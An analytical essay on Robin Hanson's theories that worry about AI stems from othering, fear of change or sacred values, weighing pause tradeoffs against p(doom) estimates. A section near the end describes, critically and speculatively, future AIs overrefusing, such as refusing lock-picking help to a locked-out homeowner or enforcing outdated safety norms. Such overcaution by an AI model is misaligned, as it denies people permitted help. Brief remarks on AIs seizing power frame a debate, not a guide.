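1. People worried about AI fear future AIs more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to murder people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless.
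2. Neither of these things is true.
3. The extra fear is therefore an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second step, because fear of something different can be justified. Carlsmith imagines a man called Bob who, unlike most people, likes to murder. If Bob gains power, parents are right to fear for their babies. Carlsmith adds that Yudkowsky and those who agree with him don't object to minds made of silicon and are generally willing to care about the welfare of AIs that can feel. This is evidence against the part of Hanson's diagnosis that attributes AI fear to prejudice against metal minds.

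Hanson defends the second step partly by arguing that AIs will resemble humans, because firms will design them to fill human jobs and the law will restrain them as it restrains people. Carlsmith finds this under-argued, because an AI trained to fit into the human economy may still not share human values, and laws that protect humans may stop working once AIs hold most of the hard power.

The other part of Hanson's defence is that future humans will differ from present ones more than people expect. Carlsmith takes this more seriously, but argues that it supports a conclusion Hanson doesn't want. If human values would drift until the future was worthless by present standards, anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to control human descendants more, but no new reason to control AIs less.

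Hanson often points out that people today are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix their descendants' values. Carlsmith replies that almost any beings would be glad that nobody had prevented their values, including beings who wanted to maximize suffering. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after thinking it over. Aristotle defended slavery, and perhaps a good argument would have changed his mind. If so, a Greek who fixed approval of slavery in his descendants would have been making a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reason has had much to do with how values change, so he can't easily use this answer. He seems left advising us not to fix our descendants' values, just as the Greeks didn't, even though the Greeks would still be horrified by the result after reflection.

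This is the strongest objection to the comparison with descendants. But Carlsmith says he still feels uneasy about shaping the values of people not yet born, and he thinks Hanson is right to connect that unease with the effort to align AI.

Commenters on Hanson's May 2023 post raised other objections to the comparison. One argued that an "us-them" axis suits differences between humans, whose values vary modestly, but that possible AIs vary in a great many dimensions. On this view, much of the danger comes from that variety, and Hanson assumes it away by putting humans at one end of a line and AI at the other. Another commenter doubted that AIs would have values at all, arguing that if automated factories kept building self-driving cars after humans had died out, few people would call that a civilization with different tastes.

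Hanson's best answer is that companies don't pick AIs at random from all possible AIs. In *This Time Is Always Different*, a 2026 post, he says that people make AIs in their own image by distilling the behaviour and ideals in human texts. That narrows the range a good deal, but it doesn't show that the resulting systems hold those ideals, which is the gap Carlsmith pointed to. Human texts are also full of conquest and deceit.

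Hanson also charges that people who "other" a group tend to think its members are all alike, a point that Carlsmith's three steps leave out. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay connected this with Hanson's doubt that AIs would unite against humans. Smart people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they united, but they don't think of themselves as a side. Another commenter answered that unless many of the AIs are reliably aligned, humans could fare much the same whether or not the AIs unite.

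### What happens when people block a technology

Hanson relies less on psychology in *This Time Is Always Different*. He now grants that most "doomers", his word for people who expect catastrophe, welcomed some earlier big changes and can point to scenarios in which the losses would be huge. He argues instead that nearly every big change of the last few centuries was unprecedented in some respect. Opponents have often blocked such changes in large regions for a time, he says, and those regions have done badly on average. He therefore wants concrete reasons to expect AI to be unusually bad before he will resist it.

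Hanson goes through the reasons people give for fearing AI, including that AIs will be smarter, might lie, will take people's jobs or don't have DNA. He rejects outright the claims that AIs are an alien species, that they will merge into one agent and that their effects can't be forecast. He would handle job losses through insurance and use legal liability to discourage the worst scenarios. He isn't persuaded that the remaining differences put AI in a class of its own.

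Hanson has three further objections to a pause. First, nobody has seen a committee hold back a change until it looked good and then allow it; such committees have "typically just blocked change indefinitely". Second, a committee able to enforce a global pause would need frighteningly large powers. Third, people learn about AI mostly by using it, so they would learn little during a pause.

Readers asked which changes anyone had blocked indefinitely. A reply in the comments cited nuclear energy as the classic example. Another reader responded with counts of operating reactors, taken from an AI search tool without checking: 94 in the United States, 63 in China, 57 in France, 34 in Russia and 26 in South Korea. Told that nuclear energy's potential had been vastly larger, the reader replied that trains, cars and antibiotics could also have spread faster.

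The reader is right that "blocked indefinitely" is too strong for nuclear power. Opposition may still have done great harm by slowing it, which would be enough to support Hanson's more modest claim about regions. But people still built hundreds of reactors while slowing and regulating the technology, so nuclear power is poor evidence that a pause on AI could never end.

Another commenter argued that regional bans are also weak evidence about a global pause, because other regions carry on and show what the banning region is losing. Part of that loss comes from falling behind its neighbours, which couldn't happen if everyone stopped together. But a global pause also strengthens one of Hanson's points, that when people have unblocked a change, outside forces made them do it. No region would be outside the pause to apply that pressure, so a mistaken pause might last longer.

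The track record may make change look better than it is. One commenter suggested that opponents who are right usually win, so the harmful changes never happen and only the better ones get counted. The problem is worse for extinction, since nobody would be left to record a change that killed everyone. Hanson accepts that AIs might kill their human ancestors but calls this "hardly something to expect". According to a reply in the comments, expecting an event means giving it more than a 50% chance. By that standard, a 20% risk of extinction would also be hardly something to expect, yet it would be a very good reason for caution.

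Hanson has meanwhile become more worried about change himself. He writes in the same post that too many big cultural changes are making the world go bad. He doesn't favour a general slowdown, because he sees little prospect of achieving one, and he sees no point in blocking a few changes at random. His own worry makes it harder for him to treat fear of change as a simple error, and his case against a pause now depends on whether a pause would work.

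### Why neither fear amounts to the sacred

People can fear change without holding anything sacred. Someone who dreads losing a job to AI may accept the loss for enough compensation, which is why Hanson's insurance proposal makes sense. People can also "other" a rival and still carefully calculate how much to trade with it or how many soldiers to station on the border. Conversely, people can hold something sacred even when it is familiar and involves no outsiders, as with medicine, Hanson's standard example.

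Hanson's ideas about othering and the sacred overlap. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he says that people tend to see outsiders in far mode, the abstract style of thought he also uses to explain the sacred. Othering unites a group, as he thinks reverence does. But people regard outsiders with suspicion rather than the devotion they give to sacred things. With AI, the outsider would be the machine, and the sacred thing would have to be something like the survival of humanity. Fear of the machine might lead a group to revere survival, but Hanson does not make that argument in the post. He published *The Sacred Shaped Hole in Our Hearts* about two weeks later, so he was thinking about both subjects at the time.

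The three explanations also predict different behaviour. If people mainly fear change, they should worry less about AI that arrives slowly, and equally rapid changes to humans should worry them about as much as rapid changes in AI. If they mainly "other" AIs, they should worry less about minds that seem more human, such as brain emulations. If they treat preventing catastrophe as sacred, they should refuse to say how much money, time or medical progress they would give up to make a catastrophe slightly less likely.

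## Does concern about AI risk refuse tradeoffs, as the theory predicts?

Hanson came close to connecting the sacred with worry about AI near the end of his March 2023 interview with Hanania. He had been describing "honeypot" topics, which absorb people's attention and lead to little of use. When Hanania suggested that AI alignment must be the biggest honeypot, Hanson replied, "It is a big honeypot," and attributed its appeal to a taste for abstraction. He said that people who enjoy decision theory or quantum mechanics can talk about alignment while knowing hardly any details, and that it seems important, "almost a comic book story".

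A few minutes later the conversation turned to vague political slogans, and Hanson said he had recently worked out why people get "abstract and floaty" about sacred topics. He didn't connect this to his earlier remark, although a listener easily could, since far mode is abstract too. He counts himself among the people who like abstraction, and his complaint was that abstract talk can drift away from concrete data, which also happens on subjects nobody considers sacred.

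Hanson kept the sacred and AI risk apart elsewhere too. He discusses the sacred in Clearer Thinking's *Systems of governance built on prediction markets (with Robin Hanson)* (2023), but he mentions existential risk there only as something institutions handle badly because they fail to combine what different people know. The notes to The Trajectory's *Robin Hanson*, an interview about what kind of intelligence should succeed humanity, link to his essay *Explain the Sacred*, but they describe his subject as civilization's loss of the ability to adapt.

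No statement by Hanson that concern about AI is sacred has come to light, so the argument has to be built from his theory:

1. People who treat something as sacred refuse to trade it for ordinary goods.
2. Many people who worry about AI treat preventing a catastrophe as sacred.
3. Good AI policy requires weighing a lower risk of catastrophe against ordinary goods, such as higher incomes.
4. These people will therefore resist the weighing that good AI policy requires.

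Hanson clearly holds the first premise. In Minds Almost Meeting's *The Sacred. with Arnold Brooks*, he describes a sense that "we shouldn't be making trade-offs between the sacred and unsacred things". The experiments on taboo tradeoffs support it, although participants relented when someone described the trade differently. Few people would dispute the third premise. The argument depends most on the second, which has the least evidence. Even if all three are true, the conclusion is about how people reason, and someone who refuses to calculate may still hold the view that a calculation would support.

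The second premise is testable in principle. People who simply think the stakes are high would change their position if the probability of catastrophe changed, or if what people must give up to prevent it changed, while people who treat preventing catastrophe as sacred would not.

### A one-year pause

An invented example shows how much the case for a pause should change with p(doom), a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. Suppose a one-year pause would cut p(doom) by a tenth of its value. At a p(doom) of 1%, the pause lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which saves 8 million lives in expectation, counting only the 8 billion people alive now. At 10%, it saves 80 million.

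The pause also costs lives, because powerful AI might cure diseases and would arrive a year later. About 60 million people die each year. If *f* is the share of a year's deaths that AI would prevent by arriving a year sooner, the pause saves more lives than it costs when

p(doom) × 0.1 × 8 billion > *f* × 60 million,

which simplifies to p(doom) > 7.5% × *f*.

| p(doom) | Expected lives the pause saves | Share of a year's deaths that faster AI must prevent for the pause to lose |
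|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3 million | more than 5% |
| 1% | 8 million | more than 13% |
| 3.9% | 31 million | more than 52% |
| 10% | 80 million | the pause wins even at 100% |
| 95% | 760 million | the pause wins even at 100% |

The figures of 0.38% and 3.9% are the median estimates that superforecasters and AI experts gave Karger and Tetlock. If faster AI would prevent a quarter of a year's deaths, the typical superforecaster should oppose this pause and the typical expert should support it. Both would be making the same calculation from different estimates, so disagreement about a pause doesn't show that either side has refused a tradeoff.

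The assumption that a pause would cut the risk by a tenth is also open to dispute. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a May 2023 conversation in which the AI researcher Katja Grace asks Hanson about delaying change to get more control over future values. Hanson answers that a delay is unlikely to make a difference in the long run. If he is right and the pause doesn't reduce the risk at all, no p(doom) would justify it. A pause could even raise the risk by giving less careful developers time to catch up.

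When people think the risk from AI is very high, it is hard to tell whether they refuse tradeoffs because they have weighed them or because they hold safety sacred. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Someone who puts the risk at 95% would find the pause in the example worthwhile even if it lowered the risk only to about 94%, and will turn down almost every offer to trade safety for speed. An observer could tell that this person was weighing the tradeoffs only if the person came to think the risk was much lower and began accepting such offers.

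Counting future generations has a similar effect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A value that large is hard to tell from the infinite value in Tetlock's definition of the sacred. But someone who reasons as Bostrom did should still be willing to trade one extinction risk against another, and should stop supporting a pause that doesn't lower the risk.

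The example also makes the tradeoff unusually easy to accept, because it compares lives with lives. Tetlock's work suggests that people who treat human survival as sacred might make this comparison calmly and object only when someone states the cost in dollars. A better test would describe the same pause to two groups, stating the loss in lives to one and as an equivalent amount of money to the other, and vary the p(doom) within each group. The theory predicts that the second group will pay less attention to the numbers.

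On Clearer Thinking, Hanson proposes an institution designed around this reluctance. People could buy "sacred money" with ordinary money but spend it only on things like health, education and charity. A hospital could pay its surgeons in it, and they could exchange it at a special bank for money to live on. Investors could bet with it in prediction markets without anyone suspecting that they would spend the winnings on luxuries like yachts. The proposal assumes that people will compare one sacred good with another if ordinary goods stay out of the comparison, so even if the second premise were true, it wouldn't rule out careful thought about AI policy.

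### How worried people treat costs

*Sacred values of future AIs* provides some of the best material for the second premise, though its subject is the values that developers train into AI systems. Its author asked the AI model Claude to score how well Hanson's correlates fit those values. Several of the closest fits describe people rather than AI systems, including the backlash when OpenAI moved away from being a nonprofit, promises not to sacrifice safety for profit, and the use of loose words such as "safe" and "responsible". All of these look like reverence, but they would also look normal in aviation, where people can worry, without revering safety, about an airline that profits from cutting corners while its passengers bear the risk.

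Grace's remarks in her conversation with Hanson support the theory a little more. In Lantz's paraphrase, she is fairly sure that a future in which a number in a ledger keeps growing would miss what she cares about, even though she isn't sure what that is. Hanson asks her how abstract it is. Someone might not mind losing a particular song if hip hop survives, or losing hip hop if music survives, and he sees no principle for deciding where to stop. Her uncertainty fits the theory because people expect the sacred to be hard to define. But Hanson also tells her that people rarely know which of their goals are fundamental, even with ordinary goals like making a profit.

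Grace was willing to talk about prices, too. Hanson asked how much more customers would pay for AI assistants, chauffeurs and cooks that had real experiences, and guessed at least 5%. She thought customers might prefer AIs without them.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI is very likely to destroy everything of value, went further in a conversation with Hanson. According to Lantz, Mowshowitz would be mostly fine with a civilization that filled the galaxy with the values of China in 2000 BC, although he doesn't share them. This is a tradeoff, because he was accepting a large loss to avoid a total one.

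Even Yudkowsky's most notorious proposal is a tradeoff. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 essay for *Time*, he wrote that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large AI training runs. He was comparing two catastrophes and saying which was worse. In Tetlock's terms this is a tragic tradeoff, one between two sacred values, so it doesn't show how Yudkowsky would treat a trade against money.

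Other researchers have calculated the tradeoffs explicitly. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2025) compare scenarios ranging from extinction to abundance by their effect on total welfare. They find that even a small chance of extinction justifies large spending on safety, and that in some cases people would do better not to develop the technology at all. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive now. They will all die anyway without a great advance in medicine, so he finds that they should often accept a high risk of catastrophe to get one. He gave the opposite advice in 2003, mainly because he counted different people's lives, and the result of a calculation should change with assumptions like that.

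Money hasn't proved taboo either. Someone who bets on extinction couldn't collect after winning, so the other side has to pay in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030.

The same difficulty is harder to solve for Hanson's favourite tool, the decision market. On Clearer Thinking, he gives the example of a firm deciding whether to fire its chief executive. Traders buy and sell the firm's stock in two markets, one where trades are cancelled if the chief executive stays and one where they are cancelled if the chief executive leaves. The gap between the two prices estimates how the firing would affect the firm's value. A government could compare a pause with no pause in the same way, using a measure like GDP. But traders have no use for winnings if everyone is dead, so they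 would price only the outcomes in which people survive, and the market would leave out the risk that a pause is supposed to reduce. Someone can reject this market as a guide to AI policy for that reason, without finding money profane.

People who worry about AI also overlap heavily with effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. *Sacred values of future AIs* mentions that others criticize effective altruists for calculating about charity at all. It would be odd if the same people were especially averse to calculation. Still, people can give a p(doom) without saying what tradeoffs they would accept, and giving a number can be a way to show that they belong to the group. This evidence also comes from a few prominent writers, so it reveals little about the 69% of Americans who seemed to support a six-month pause, and the theory may well fit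 them better.

The journalist's essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* offers a different reading of the dispute. It compares two competing stories about AI's future, one of which treats AI as normal technology, to the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck. Someone who switches between whole pictures is hardly weighing tradeoffs, but that applies to the reassuring story as much as to the other one.

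Hanson himself shows some of the correlates. In Lantz's paraphrase, he fears that people will block growth and stay in the solar system until they slowly decay, when their descendants could have filled the nearest million galaxies. He presents these as the two options and picks the galaxies, which is much like fearing a slippery slope, since a civilization could presumably pause for a year and still get there. He has also written that truth-seeking among intellectuals is the best candidate for what he holds sacred, and that he is reluctant to trade it for other things. Yet he thinks serving it well takes long and careful thought, so his own example shows that people can revere something and still calculate about it.

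People can make absolute statements and still weigh tradeoffs. Suppose the heads of an AI company say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, which sounds like a sacred commitment. Suppose they also want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable AI may become, measure its ability with a common test, and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The theory predicts that people resist measuring what they hold sacred, but these people would be proposing a measurement to protect human control. Their commitment would be untested, though, until the company had to give something up to keep it.

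### If AI systems had sacred values

*Sacred values of future AIs* applies Hanson's theory to AIs themselves. Its author imagines many different AIs that need shared values to get along with each other. If Hanson is right about groups, they may treat one of those values as sacred. The most likely candidates are helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, because developers train most AIs to have them. The author calls the idea very speculative, since Hanson's theory would have to be true of people and also apply to AIs, and the training would have to work fairly well.

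In this scenario, AIs hold these values too reverently and so serve them badly, whereas safety researchers usually worry that AIs won't hold them or will only pretend to. Such an AI might refuse to tell a locked-out homeowner how to pick a lock, because information about locks could be harmful. It wouldn't check whether its refusals prevented any harm or just sent people to worse sources. It might also deny that honesty and harmlessness ever conflict. The author suggests asking AIs to state the tradeoff when they refuse, measuring what refusals achieve, and telling AIs why they might be tempted to treat their values as sacred.

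An AI's refusal to discuss locks today is weak evidence for this prediction, because its developers may have trained it to refuse, with no group of AIs involved. The author limits the prediction to future AIs whose need to coordinate outweighs the pressure to be useful. That pressure will be strong as long as customers can switch to a product that refuses less.

### Devotion and firm rules

One commenter on the post accuses Hanson of ignoring the benefits of the sacred. If people saw democracy as one good among many, the commenter argues, elected governments with armies would soon find strong reasons to take direct control. The commenter also argues that without a sense of the sacred, teachers would put in less effort for more pay, and that much good work in art and research gets done only because people care about it more than their wages justify. The commenter suspects that humanity won't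 survive AI without something like sacred devotion to its survival.

This is an argument about public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped provide them. A company that slows down to make its AI safer bears the whole loss, while the benefit is spread over 8 billion people. A company that weighs only its own losses and gains will usually not slow down.

Another commenter answers that people can value something without holding it sacred. People who valued democracy this way would treat protecting it as an ordinary engineering problem and would probably design better policies. A third commenter doubts this, arguing that people in Britain came to revere personal liberty, private property and the consent of the governed before they revered democracy, and that this led to good policy. In Russia, the commenter says, the tsar treated democracy as an engineering problem and rigged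 elections to the Duma. The commenter adds that governments value a small deficit without holding it sacred, and have had little success in achieving one.

The deficit is a good counterexample to the idea that calm valuing is enough, but transport safety supports it. American regulators put a dollar value on preventing a death when they assess new rules, and flying is extremely safe. A few examples are not conclusive, but they suggest that devotion helps most when people are tempted not to contribute, and calculation when they are deciding what to contribute.

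People can also have calculated reasons for a rule that allows no exceptions. Suppose each exception to a safety rule carries a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster. Each one may look worth the risk, but after 50 the chance of at least one disaster is about 39%. Fear of a slippery slope is reasonable when each exception makes the next one easier to justify. Competition increases the danger. If ten companies estimate the danger of the same step and any of them can take it, the one with the lowest estimate will go first, and that estimate is likely to be too low. If the harm is extinction, nobody can correct the estimate afterwards. A firm rule that binds all ten companies prevents the one with the lowest estimate from going ahead.

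Firm rules can also do irreversible harm, as when people die waiting for a cure that a pause has delayed. A rule can also outlive its purpose, as in the post's example of safety norms from 2025 that AIs still enforce in 2030 after the threats have changed. Someone who adopted a rule for calculated reasons should be able to say what evidence would lead them to relax it, while someone who holds it sacred will probably be offended at being asked.
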